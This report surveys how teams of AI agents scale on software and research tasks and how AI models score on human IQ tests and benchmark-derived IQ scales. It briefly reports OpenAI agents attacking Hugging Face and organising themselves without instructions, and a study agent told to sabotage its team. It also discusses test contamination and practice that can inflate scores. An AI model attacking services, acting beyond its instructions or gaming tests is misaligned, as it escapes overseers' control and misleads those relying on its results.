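Each doubling of the team added an average of 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points after that. The gain took far more agent-hours, 6,144 for the largest team against 6 for the single agent, but one agent would need more than eight months to work that many hours. Larger teams were also faster. On pandoc, 128 agents passed 30 percent of the tests within half an hour, while 8 agents took an hour and a half and the single agent had not reached 30 percent after two hours.

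These teams had no coordinator. Each agent announced which part it would take, wrote and tested the code, and merged it into a shared copy of the program. With 1,024 agents, some specialized in merging other agents' work. An agent with finished code contacted several of them and gave the code to the first to respond.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* that 100 agents can do better as ten small teams than as one big team. They gave a small open model 12 tasks, such as speeding up code for GPUs, and let each agent work for 12 hours. Each task had a program that scored every attempt. Agents in a team used a shared forum to post what they had tried. Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On the four tasks where the researchers also tried a single team of 100, the ten small teams beat it by 8 to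 30 percent.

The explanation combines teamwork with the gain from choosing the best of many attempts. If scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, then

expected best of *N* attempts = *μ* + *σa<sub>N</sub>*

Here *a<sub>N</sub>* is the same gain as from picking the best of *N* drafts with a perfect judge, about 1.5 for ten attempts and 2.5 for 100. On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, lone agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula predicts about 82 points for the best of 100 lone agents and 92 for the best of ten teams. A single team of 100 would be expected to score only the average for teams of that size, because it produces one result and there are no others to choose from.

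That average fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents. Wang and colleagues suspect that agents in a large team copy each other until they all pursue the same solution. The software may also have contributed, since the forum's index in the largest teams listed only the newest and unread posts. The researchers ran each of the larger team sizes only one to five times.

The results probably differ from those for pandoc because the tasks differ. A document converter has hundreds of parts that different agents can write, whereas a piece of GPU code needs one good design, and agents that all work on improving it soon get in each other's way. The best team structure also varies. Teams with a coordinator did best at financial analysis in Kim and colleagues' study, but on three of Wang and colleagues' tasks they did worse than both forum teams and lone agents.

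More agents also cannot fully replace time. For agents that do AI research, *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula in which performance depends on

*g* = *α* log(*γt* + 1) log(*βN* + 1)

where *N* is the number of agents, *t* is the time and the Greek letters are constants. The score out of 100 is 100*g*/(*g* + 1). Because of the logarithms, each further doubling of the team adds less and less to the score. And because the two logarithms multiply, even an enormous team achieves almost nothing if it has almost no time.

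### Team size and cost in web development

In 1975 the computer scientist Frederick Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the newcomers need training and add lines of communication. In a November 2026 study, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu looked for a similar effect in AI agents. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system, and counted the tokens used.

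The total number of tokens used rose as the team grew. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight agents and then rose, so beyond that size the total grew faster than the team.

Eight is not necessarily the best team size, because the experiment measured token use and not the quality of the applications. A team of 16 might have built something worth the extra tokens. Token use per agent also naturally falls at first, since more agents are sharing one job.

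In a separate test by Wu and colleagues, teamwork again made little difference when token use was nearly equal. A team of agents with fixed roles under a coordinator completed 85.7 percent of the required functions, compared with 82.0 percent for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but the team took 34 percent longer.

### Agent teams at work in 2026

Developers have also used teams for large projects. In February 2026, Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. The resulting 100,000-line compiler can compile Linux, one of the largest programs in common use. Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compilers, reviewed the code. Willison reports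 in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner was impressed but compared it to a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might produce.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, had teams of agents rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without the source code or internet access. With Cursor's new system, every mix of models passed an entire test suite of millions of queries, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. Powerful models divided up the work, and in some mixes cheaper models wrote the code. In Cursor's own account, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin (2026) credits better coordination with delivering similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

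Cursor's earlier system coordinated its agents poorly. One agent merged all the changes and became a bottleneck, and the agents got stuck in conflicting edits when they tried to build SQLite. In the new system, which could make 1,000 changes per second, two planning agents sometimes independently designed the same part in different ways. Cursor had to write its own software for tracking changes and make the agents record their decisions in shared documents.

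These projects had clear targets and thorough tests, which many projects lack. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on code did worse than one alone.

OpenAI now trains its models for teamwork. They sometimes train alongside other agents and have tools for messaging each other, according to OpenAI's Noam Brown, cited in Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and divided the work among teams they had formed without instructions. Kim and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, so their results may understate what newer models can do together.

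### Many players against one better player

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. They had a day to vote on each move, and four strong young players advised them. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

Extra voters could improve the World's play only if one of them found a better move and the others recognized it. The World still played far better than its average member would have, largely because many voters followed the analysis of one adviser, Irina Krush. Kasparov said he had put more effort into this game than into any other. It was only one game, but it shows that a very large group may not play as well as one stronger player. Chess is poorly suited to crowds because nobody can work on move 30 before move 29, and no program in 1999 could tell the voters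 for certain which move was best.

AI teams can have the same trouble making use of their best member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had four different models discuss each question for four rounds and then vote. On five benchmarks, the teams scored 6.3 to 41.1 percent below their best member. Telling the agents who the expert was did not close the gap, because they tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did so more. Compromising also meant that a single agent told to sabotage the team did little damage.

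Copies of one model have no expert among them to ignore, but they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of *r*, then averaging the estimates of *n* agents is only as good as averaging those of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

agents with unrelated errors. With *r* = 0.2, a hundred agents count as 4.8 and a million count as 5. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate from a small trial how many members of a team contribute independent evidence, and whether that number has a ceiling.

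When an automatic scorer is available, using more agents can sometimes make up for a weaker model. Wang and colleagues compared their small model with OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at equal cost. On one task, translating a difficult proof into a form that a computer can check, eight teams of ten small agents scored 52.0 points, and five GPT-5.6 Sol agents scored 47.9. The small teams won on four of the eight tasks compared.

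### The case for very large numbers of copies

Some writers argue that enough copies would amount to a new capability even if no copy were smarter than a human expert. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this "collective superintelligence" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

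The numbers are plausible for a cluster like the imaginary company's. A person typing 40 words a minute produces less than one token per second, so a copy that writes 50 tokens per second is more than 50 times as fast, and it works day and night. If the model were as good as an expert programmer, 1.8 million copies could check a huge body of software for security faults within days. No human expert, however brilliant, could do that in a lifetime, but an IQ test would not measure this difference.

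Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, questions whether large groups of agents can dramatically increase what AI can do. The findings on copied mistakes and diminishing returns support that doubt, since a million agents that share a blind spot will all miss the same error.

The case for running many copies is strongest for tasks that divide into many parts, each with a reliable check. These include rebuilding a known program, as the work on pandoc, SQLite and the C compiler shows, and searching for mathematical proofs. The Navier–Stokes proof is the strongest example, because it was new and no single agent could have written that much in a reasonable time. But OpenAI was also using a very strong model.

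The case for running many copies is much weaker when each step depends on the one before, as in the planning tasks in Minecraft, or when nobody can check the answers. Extra copies also help little when the work has to wait for the outside world. By Amdahl's law, if a single copy would spend a tenth of a research project waiting for laboratory results, a million copies could finish it at most ten times as fast.

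## Giving human IQ tests to AI models

The gains from extra hardware so far have been in speed, loss, success rates and game ratings, none of which is an IQ score. The best-known IQ scores for AI models come from Tracking AI, a website by the journalist Maxim Lott that tests models daily and lists their answers. Its main IQ test is a free online one from Mensa Norway, a branch of the society for people with high IQs.

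### How 35 puzzles become an IQ score

The Mensa test has 35 picture puzzles called matrices. Each shows a grid of nine cells with the last one empty, and the test-taker picks the figure that completes the pattern. In a very easy puzzle, the top row might show circles containing one, two and three dots, the middle row squares containing one, two and three dots, and the bottom row triangles containing one and two dots. The answer would be a triangle containing three dots.

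All the models failed when Lott gave them the pictures in early 2024. GPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about a picture it had misread, so Lott rewrote the puzzles in words, precisely enough that a smart blind person could in theory draw them. Lott's *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024) reports two runs per model. GPT-4 averaged 13 right answers, an IQ of 85 by Mensa Norway's human norms.

Mensa Norway gives no scores below 85. Each puzzle is worth about 3 points at that end of the scale, so Lott extended it downward at the same rate. With six options per puzzle, random guessing gets 35/6 = 5.83 right on average, which is 7.17 fewer than GPT-4. The score for guessing is therefore

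85 − 3 × 7.17 = 63.5

A program that picks letters at random thus has an "IQ" of 63.5. Claude 3, which Anthropic released that week, became the first model to score above 100.

Tracking AI now gives the original pictures to models that accept images and the puzzles described in words to those that don't, according to Mreža's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026). If a model refuses to answer, the site may ask up to ten times, and the latest answer counts. The published score is a rolling average of recent runs, seven according to TAO Daily's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*.

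Averaging several runs makes a score steadier without raising it, unlike picking the best run. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of solving each of 35 puzzles. The number it solves in one run then has a standard deviation of √(35 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 2.4 puzzles, or about 7 IQ points at 3 points per puzzle. An average of seven runs has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. The real variation is probably smaller, since a model tends to solve the same puzzles every time, but a lead of two or three points still means little.

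Anyone can find the Mensa puzzles online, so a model's training data may include them or discussions of their answers. Testers call this contamination. To reduce the risk, Lott also gives the models a test with questions that have never appeared on the internet.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

| Date | Model | Public Mensa test | Unpublished test |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | GPT-4 | 85 | – |
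| March 2024 | Claude 3 | above 100 | – |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | 116 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 147 | – |
| Early April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 150 | – |
| April 2026 | Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and GPT-5.4 Pro (tie) | 145 | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | – | 136 |

CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* gives both scores for o3, and Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* (2025) gives the 147. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reports the record of 150, but later in April GPT-5.4 Pro scored 145, the same as Grok.

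In July, several versions of GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the unpublished test, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 130. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) calls this the first score above 130 on that test. The GPT-5.6 versions that worked from images also scored 136. The versions may have tied because they all miss the same few questions, or because 136 is close to the highest score the test can give.

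Models have clearly become much better at these puzzles. The top score on the unpublished questions in July 2026 was 20 points above o3's score 15 months earlier, and contamination is less likely to explain that gain than a gain on the public test. It is much less clear how many points of human intelligence the gain represents, because the scores depend heavily on how Lott presents the puzzles.

### Words against pictures

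In June 2025, GPT-4o scored 91 when given the puzzles in words and 63 when given them as pictures, according to *From OpenAI's o3 to Grok-3 Vision* (2025). Random guessing would also score 63. OpenAI's o3 scored 86 with pictures. It led that month's ranking with 135 when given the puzzles in words, and the ten best models were all given them in words, according to Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025).

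By April 2026 some models had caught up on pictures. These pairs of scores are from Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?*, which lists Tracking AI's results for that month:

| Model | In words | With pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 141 | 132 |
| GPT-5.3 | 136 | 109 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 130 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |

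Claude Opus 4.6 scores 130 or 82 on an IQ test, depending on the test's format. A psychologist who found a 48-point gap between two versions of the same test would conclude that at least one version was measuring something other than reasoning, such as eyesight.

Describing a puzzle in words also solves part of it. The description "a triangle with two dots" already separates the shape from the number of dots, and the puzzle is mostly about noticing that those two things vary. But a person would probably find the worded puzzle harder than the picture, because they would have to keep nine descriptions in mind. The human norms come from people who saw the pictures, so they don't strictly apply to a model that reads descriptions.

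Poor image reading explains only part of the low scores, at least in older models. In *Does ChatGPT Belong in Mensa?*, Cohen (2024) describes research at the University of Southern California in which many models still failed when given the puzzles in words.

The score in the last row of the table is probably due to a fault in the testing. A score of 73 corresponds to about nine right answers, only three more than guessing would produce. Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) reports that the model that scored 73 on the public test had the highest score, 130, on the unpublished one, though it calls the model GPT-5.5 Pro. A model that can solve unpublished puzzles should be able to solve worded versions of public ones. Refusals, or answers that the site's software could not read, would explain the result better than a lack of ability.

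### Contamination and practice

The 20-point gap between o3's scores on the two tests is consistent with contamination but does not prove it. CryptoSlate describes the unpublished test as harder, which could also explain the gap. Good norms would correct for the difficulty, since people would also get fewer questions right, but outsiders cannot check the norms of an unpublished test.

Published tests do end up in training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models on four well-known questionnaires about personality and values, and found signs of contamination in all of them. The models could usually tell which trait a question was meant to measure. The more advanced ones could also choose answers that produced a requested score almost exactly. These were not IQ tests, and a questionnaire is easier to memorize than a set of pictures,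 but a model could still memorize an IQ test's answer key, since a list of puzzle numbers and answer letters is very short.

Lott's worded puzzles did not exist before 2024, so the earliest models could not have memorized them. Later models may have been able to, because Tracking AI has a searchable database of questions and models' full responses. Even the unpublished questions reach the AI companies' servers whenever Lott runs the test.

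Keeping questions secret does not prevent practice on similar ones. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) describes a program that generates matrix puzzles from letters and symbols and checks the answers automatically. The program is meant for testing, but a developer could use the same technique to train a model on a million puzzles. The model would then do well on new matrices, but its score would be weaker evidence of how it handles unfamiliar problems. Human norms assume that test-takers have had little practice.

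### Answer options, time limits and the top of the scale

Multiple-choice tests give credit for lucky guesses. A model that can solve 20 of the 35 Mensa puzzles and guesses on the other 15 will get 2.5 more right on average, which adds about 7 IQ points. Multiple choice also lets a model check each option against the pattern instead of working out the answer from scratch. For these reasons, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* presents its generated puzzles in two forms, one with eight options and one in which the model must write the missing cell.

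People have 25 minutes to solve the Mensa test's 35 puzzles, or about 43 seconds per puzzle. Tracking AI sets no such limit, which favors models that write long chains of reasoning. A limit would be hard to apply fairly. A model that needs a minute per puzzle would run out of time after 25 puzzles, but a company with enough machines could run all 35 at once and finish in a minute. The extra hardware would raise the model's IQ score without changing its answers.

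Longer reasoning can improve a model's answers. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 147 and the cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 141, according to Analytics Vidhya, but the difference is only about two puzzles and could be due to chance.

A few puzzles decide the ranking among the top models. If every puzzle after the 13th also adds about 3 points, a perfect score is 85 + 22 × 3 = 151. By that rough conversion, GPT-5.4 Pro's record of 150 was nearly perfect, the April tie at 145 meant two wrong answers, and Gemini's 141 meant about three. Even a far better model could not score above the maximum, and the human norms are least reliable at this end of the scale.

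### Eighteen models on a 14-part test

Matrices are only one type of IQ question. Sherif Abdelkarim of the University of California, Irvine, and four colleagues gave 18 models a broader test, a self-scoring set of 14 types of verbal, numerical and visual tasks first published in 1996. They set each model to give its most likely answer every time, to reduce random variation. Petrova (2026) summarizes the results in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*.

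The smallest models, with about 7 billion weights, scored between 89 and 110, and the largest between 111 and 131. Within these totals, results varied widely by task. GPT-4 answered 79 percent of the verbal questions correctly but only 53 percent of the numerical ones. The best models had an estimated IQ of about 125 on text and 103 on pictures. No model scored above 20 percent on finding the missing number in a pattern, and none solved any of the puzzles that involved counting shapes hidden in a larger figure.

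Changing only the instructions also changed the score. Microsoft's Bing Chat offered creative, precise and balanced modes, which ran on the same model with different hidden instructions. The creative mode scored up to 132, the precise mode scored slightly lower, and the balanced mode scored lowest.

In another experiment, one model criticized another's answers, and the model that had been criticized then tried again. A small model improved when a large one criticized it, but a large model got worse with a small critic. Large models gained almost nothing from criticizing their own answers, so a second copy of the same model helped little here.

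Abdelkarim's team wanted to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on knowledge. The test is only partly suited to this. Finding synonyms, for instance, depends on vocabulary, and language models have large vocabularies. The test has also been in print since 1996, so it may well be in their training data. The study does show that one total score can combine a near-perfect skill with one that is entirely missing, but the models tested are too old to show how well current models count hidden shapes.

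### High IQs with low strict accuracy

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, goes further and argues that human IQ tests cannot measure language models at all. The November 2025 study covers fluid reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing. The models' IQs ranged from 85 to 121, but according to the abstract, their strict accuracy on knowledge questions was near zero.

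Reddy graded every answer in two ways. Under strict grading, an answer counts only if it matches the expected one exactly. If the expected answer is "Paris", a model that replies with a full sentence about Paris being the capital of France gets nothing. Under the second method, another AI model judges whether the main idea is right. These are the results for four of the models, with the judge's score first and the strict score second:

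| Model | IQ | Fluid reasoning | Knowledge | Mathematics | Reading and writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 121.4 | 67% / 40% | 36% / 100% | 80% / 24% | 66% / 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 115.0 | 78% / 58% | 56% / 100% | 98% / 30% | 84% / 20% |
| GPT-5 | 100.0 | 84% / 56% | 48% / 100% | 97% / 28% | 76% / 10% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.0 | 79% / 58% | 62% / 100% | 86% / 30% | 80% / 10% |

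The grading method can explain the gaps in mathematics and in reading and writing. When a model puts a correct answer in a sentence, the judge accepts it, as any human examiner would, but exact matching marks it wrong. The gap is smaller in fluid reasoning, where the two methods agree fairly well, with a correlation of 0.685.

The knowledge column contradicts the abstract's claim of near-zero strict accuracy. Every model's strict accuracy was 100 percent, and the judge's scores were lower. Long-winded answers cannot cause this, because an answer that exactly matches the expected one should also satisfy the judge. Reddy calculates that eight models guessing by coin flip would all get 50 questions right only once in about 10<sup>120</sup> tries, and treats this as evidence against the whole idea of giving such tests to machines. But the calculation rules out only luck. An error in the grading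 software would produce the same column and is a much simpler explanation.

The IQ figures also have problems. The judge gave Claude 3 Opus higher marks than Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four abilities, yet Claude 3 Opus's IQ is 36 points lower. Reddy also computed IQs with item response theory, which places test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored 80.7 instead of 121.4. The usual IQ formula needs the average and spread of human scores on the same questions, and Reddy gives neither. The study shows how much grading matters, but its IQs are too unreliable to support its conclusion about machines in general.

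### ChatGPT's verbal IQ in 2023

Psychologists had already seen high scores alongside odd failures. In March 2023, the Finnish clinical psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT most of the verbal part of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a test that psychologists use with patients. ChatGPT scored a verbal IQ of 155. That figure is an extrapolation, because the test's norm sample included only 2,450 people.

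In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, Roivainen reported that ChatGPT could not give the first name of the father of Sebastian's children. It replied that it did not know which Sebastian the question meant. People with a large vocabulary and wide knowledge can usually solve such riddles, so a vocabulary test can provide some evidence of how well a person reasons. ChatGPT had learned from far more text than anyone could read, so its vocabulary was much weaker evidence of its reasoning ability.

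Another clinical psychologist objected in *Debunking LLM "IQ Test" Results* that IQ questions rest on assumptions about working memory and earlier exposure that do not hold for AI. Repeating a list of digits backward, for example, is hard for people because they have to remember the list, while a language model still has it in its context window. Some tasks also need changes before a model can take them. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), which used a later edition of the Wechsler test, turned spoken questions and physical materials into text prompts and gave the visual tasks only to models that accept images.

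### A 960-line program with an average IQ

Twenty years before ChatGPT took the Wechsler test, a student project showed how little a program might need to get an average IQ score. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that identified the type of question by looking for keywords such as "number" and "sequence". For a series such as 3, 6, 12, 24, the program tried a few common rules, found that each number was double the one before, and answered 48. For questions about word beginnings and endings, it searched a list of about 25,000 words.

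The program averaged 96 on 12 tests, with scores from 59 to 112.5. Sanghi and Dowe helped it considerably by reformatting most of the questions by hand and giving it the average score of a random guess on picture questions, which it could not read. The psychologist Hans Eysenck wrote eight of the tests, which used many number and letter series. The program averaged 106 on those eight and 78 on the other four.

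Sanghi and Dowe wrote that, apart from minor matters such as memory and speed, a computer's intelligence presumably depends almost entirely on its software. Their own program, for example, would apply the same few rules on the imaginary company's 4,000 nodes and get the same score.

In 2011 Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged computer scientists to have their machines take real IQ tests, starting with IBM's quiz-show winner Watson. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) replied that a small program had already done well on such tests and that nobody would call it intelligent. Psychologists have refined IQ tests for over a century to work on people, and the tests leave out abilities that almost everyone has. A person who can continue a difficult number series can also hold a conversation and recognize a cat, but the program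 could do neither.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compared picking questions that machines still fail to the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. Such a test separates people from the machines of its time and has to be replaced whenever machines improve. They also pointed out that machines have no norm population, because "the average machine" means nothing when anyone can write a program that fails the easy questions and solves the hard ones. They still thought IQ tests were better than any other test AI researchers had at the time, and proposed building new tests with a mathematical measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on who takes the test. Such a measure would not have been enough by itself, since the little program had also scored slightly better than people on an early test of this kind.

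Today's language models are much harder to dismiss than that program, because the same model that solves matrices can also write software and prove theorems, and nobody programmed it with rules for IQ questions. *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, reviewed about 30 earlier programs and found that very few could handle more than one kind of test. It recommended using many kinds of problems, with software that generates new examples, so that neither memorized answers nor a single specialized method would be enough. Tracking AI's public test instead has 35 fixed puzzles of one kind.

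## Turning benchmark scores into an IQ figure

Some published IQ figures for AI models come from benchmark results in mathematics, programming and science, converted to an IQ-like scale, rather than from an IQ test. These benchmarks cover many more skills than Tracking AI's 35 puzzles. The conversion is hard because an IQ score gives a person's rank among other people, while a benchmark score only gives the share of tasks a model got right.

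### AI IQ and its 12 benchmarks

In May 2026, Ryan Shea, an engineer and investor who co-founded the blockchain platform Stacks, launched AI IQ, a website with estimated IQs for more than 50 language models. According to VentureBeat (2026), Shea takes results from 12 existing benchmarks and sorts them into four groups:

| Group | Benchmarks | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 | Puzzles with colored grids |
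| Mathematical | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, FrontierMath Tier 4, AIME, ProofBench | Contest and research problems |
| Programming | Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Verified, SciCode | Command-line work, software repairs, scientific code |
| Academic | Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, GPQA Diamond | Expert questions, mostly in science |

For each benchmark, Shea has drawn a curve that assigns an IQ to every possible score. The site calls these curves "hand-calibrated". If a benchmark is easy, or if its answers have probably leaked into training data, its curve has a low maximum, to keep it from inflating scores above 100. Harder benchmarks have higher maximums. The converted results give each model a score for each group, and the final figure is a plain average:

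IQ = (abstract + mathematical + programming + academic) / 4

A model with group scores of 140, 130, 128 and 126 would thus have an IQ of 131.

Many models have not been tested on all 12 benchmarks. A model needs results in at least two of the four groups, and the calculation is designed to lower its score for missing results. Suppose a model has 130 in mathematics and 126 in programming, and the software fills in 110 for each of the other two groups. Its IQ is then 119, although it averaged 128 in the groups with results. The penalty stops companies from gaining by publishing only their best results, but it also means a model's IQ can rise because someone ran another test on it.

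In mid-May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with an IQ figure of about 136, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 132. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had about 131, and several Chinese models had between 112 and 118.

### How the choice of curve changes the IQ

The IQ figure depends heavily on the curve used to convert the benchmark score, as an invented benchmark with 200 programming tasks illustrates. One model solves 120 tasks, or 60 percent, and a better one solves 160, or 80 percent. Each of the three curves below consists of two straight lines, one from 0 to 50 percent and one from 50 to 100 percent.

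| Curve | IQ for 0% | IQ for 50% | IQ for 100% | Model that solves 60% | Model that solves 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 100 | 150 | 110 | 130 |
| B (treats the tasks as harder) | 80 | 120 | 160 | 128 | 144 |
| C (has a low maximum) | 70 | 100 | 115 | 103 | 109 |

The weaker model's 120 solved tasks convert to an IQ of 103, 110 or 128, depending on the curve. The gap between the two models shrinks from 20 points under curve A to 6 under curve C.

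The choice of curve can even change which model comes first overall. If the weaker programmer scores 120 on another benchmark and the stronger one scores 108, the stronger programmer has the higher average under curve A (119 to 115) but the lower average under curve C (108.5 to 111.5). The models at the top of AI IQ's ranking are only a few points apart, so other reasonable curves might well put them in a different order. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the site shows the shape of each curve but, according to VentureBeat, doesn't publish the raw data or the exact conversions as open datasets.

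The norm sample's results determine the curve for a human IQ test, so the publisher cannot choose it. Shea's curves are not based on such a sample, and one would be of little use for the hardest benchmarks. If 99 percent of adults could not solve a single FrontierMath problem, a model that solved one would rank above 99 percent of people and have an IQ of about 135. To work out how much a second or tenth solution should add, a tester would need a sample of many thousands of ordinary adults, or a sample of mathematicians, which would no longer give an IQ in the usual sense.

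The low scores are just as odd. AI IQ puts GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of late 2023, at about 75, a score that about 95 percent of people exceed on a human test. Yet GPT-4 Turbo could write working programs, which most people cannot do.

The plain average causes a less obvious problem. People who do very well on one test usually do somewhat less well on others, so a person who scores 130 on four different tests is rarer than someone who scores 130 on one of them. If each test has an SD of 15 and any two of them have a correlation of *r*, the average of the four has an SD of

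15 × √((1 + 3*r*)/4)

If people's scores on the four groups each have a standard deviation (SD) of 15 and correlate at *r* = 0.5, the average of the four has an SD of 11.9. Someone with an average of 130 is then 2.5 SDs above the mean, which is an IQ of 138. Publishers of human tests correct for this by calculating norms for the total score. Doing the same for AI IQ would require knowing how people's results on its four groups correlate, and no one has given a large sample of people all 12 benchmarks.

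Shea also publishes an "EQ", or emotional intelligence score, which required another manual adjustment. Half of the score comes from a benchmark judged by a Claude model. Because the judge may favor models from its own family, Shea subtracts 200 Elo points from every Anthropic model's result on that benchmark. On the usual Elo scale, this assumes that the judge's bias would raise an Anthropic model's expected score against an equal opponent from 50 to 76 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 still had the highest EQ, about 132.

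### What a single number is good for

Shea's supporters value the site because it makes the market easier to understand. At least 14 companies offer the models that AI IQ covers, and each tends to advertise the benchmarks that favor its own models. VentureBeat quotes Brian Vellmure, a business strategist, who found that the ranking matched personal experience. The site also plots IQ against the cost of a standard job. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b has an IQ of about 107 and costs about $0.20 for that job, while GPT-5.5 costs more than $30. A company that wants to sort a million invoices can use that comparison whether or not a score of 107 resembles a human IQ.

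This is a good argument for combining benchmarks, but the combined score doesn't have to be an IQ. A scale from 0 to 1,000 would work equally well for the company, and nobody would think that 500 was the level of the average person. AI IQ's documentation describes the IQ scale as a frame of reference, "not a claim of equivalence", according to *AI Benchmarking Site Maps LLMs on a Human IQ Scale*. People tend to leave out that disclaimer when they share a chart of models plotted along a human bell curve.

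Other critics object to any single number because models are often excellent at one thing and poor at another that looks easier. A model with group scores of 160, 160, 100 and 100 has the same average as one that scores 130 in all four groups, but the difference matters a great deal to a buyer who needs the third skill.

### An Olympiad medal as a "math IQ"

Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* counts people instead of using hand-drawn curves. If a machine matches an achievement that only one person in a million reaches, it gets the IQ that only one person in a million has. Mathematics suits this method because its contests publish their results. The best-known contest is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), held yearly for high-school students. Each country may enter six people, and a perfect score is 42 points.

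About five Americans win an IMO gold medal each year, out of roughly 4.1 million people born in the same year. That is one in 820,000. On the bell curve, one person in 820,000 is at least 4.71 SDs above the mean, so

math IQ = 100 + 15 × 4.71 = 171

The other rows follow in the same way. The AIME in the first row is an American contest that students must qualify for.

| Achievement | Americans per year | Rarity | "Math IQ" | First AI to match it |
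|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying for the AIME | about 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 | OpenAI's o1 (2024) |
| A place on the IMO team | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof (2024) |
| IMO gold medal | about 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 | Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
| Perfect IMO score | about 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 | Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note 3.0 (2026) |

These figures are based on real counts of people, which is a clear advantage over AI IQ. But the method requires the number of people who could win a medal, and the counts only include those who did.

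The math IQ assigned to a gold medal depends heavily on the limit of six students per team. Nearly every American who makes the team wins gold, so a place on the team and a gold medal are only one point apart. If the United States could send 60 students and 40 of them won gold, the rarity would fall to one in about 100,000 and the math IQ of a gold medal to 164, even though the problems would be just as hard and the medalists just as strong. The figure also depends on the country. In a small country with 41,000 births a year and one gold medal every other year, the same medal would correspond to a math IQ of 163.

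Most teenagers never train for an olympiad. If only one in ten of those who could win gold with years of coaching gets that coaching, then 50 people in each birth year have the ability, and a gold medal corresponds to an IQ of 163. If only one in a hundred gets it, the figure is 155. Each tenfold error in the count changes the figure by about 8 points, so the method works with a rough count, but undiscovered talent always makes the figure too high.

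Age is another difficulty. A norm sample for a human test compares people of about the same age, and the IMO compares teenagers. Canary Institute concludes from the row for a perfect score that at most 50 people in the United States are comparable to the best AI systems. That figure is consistent with half a person per birth year over a century, but it assumes that nobody gets better at mathematics after high school, so it leaves out professional mathematicians who learned the subject at university.

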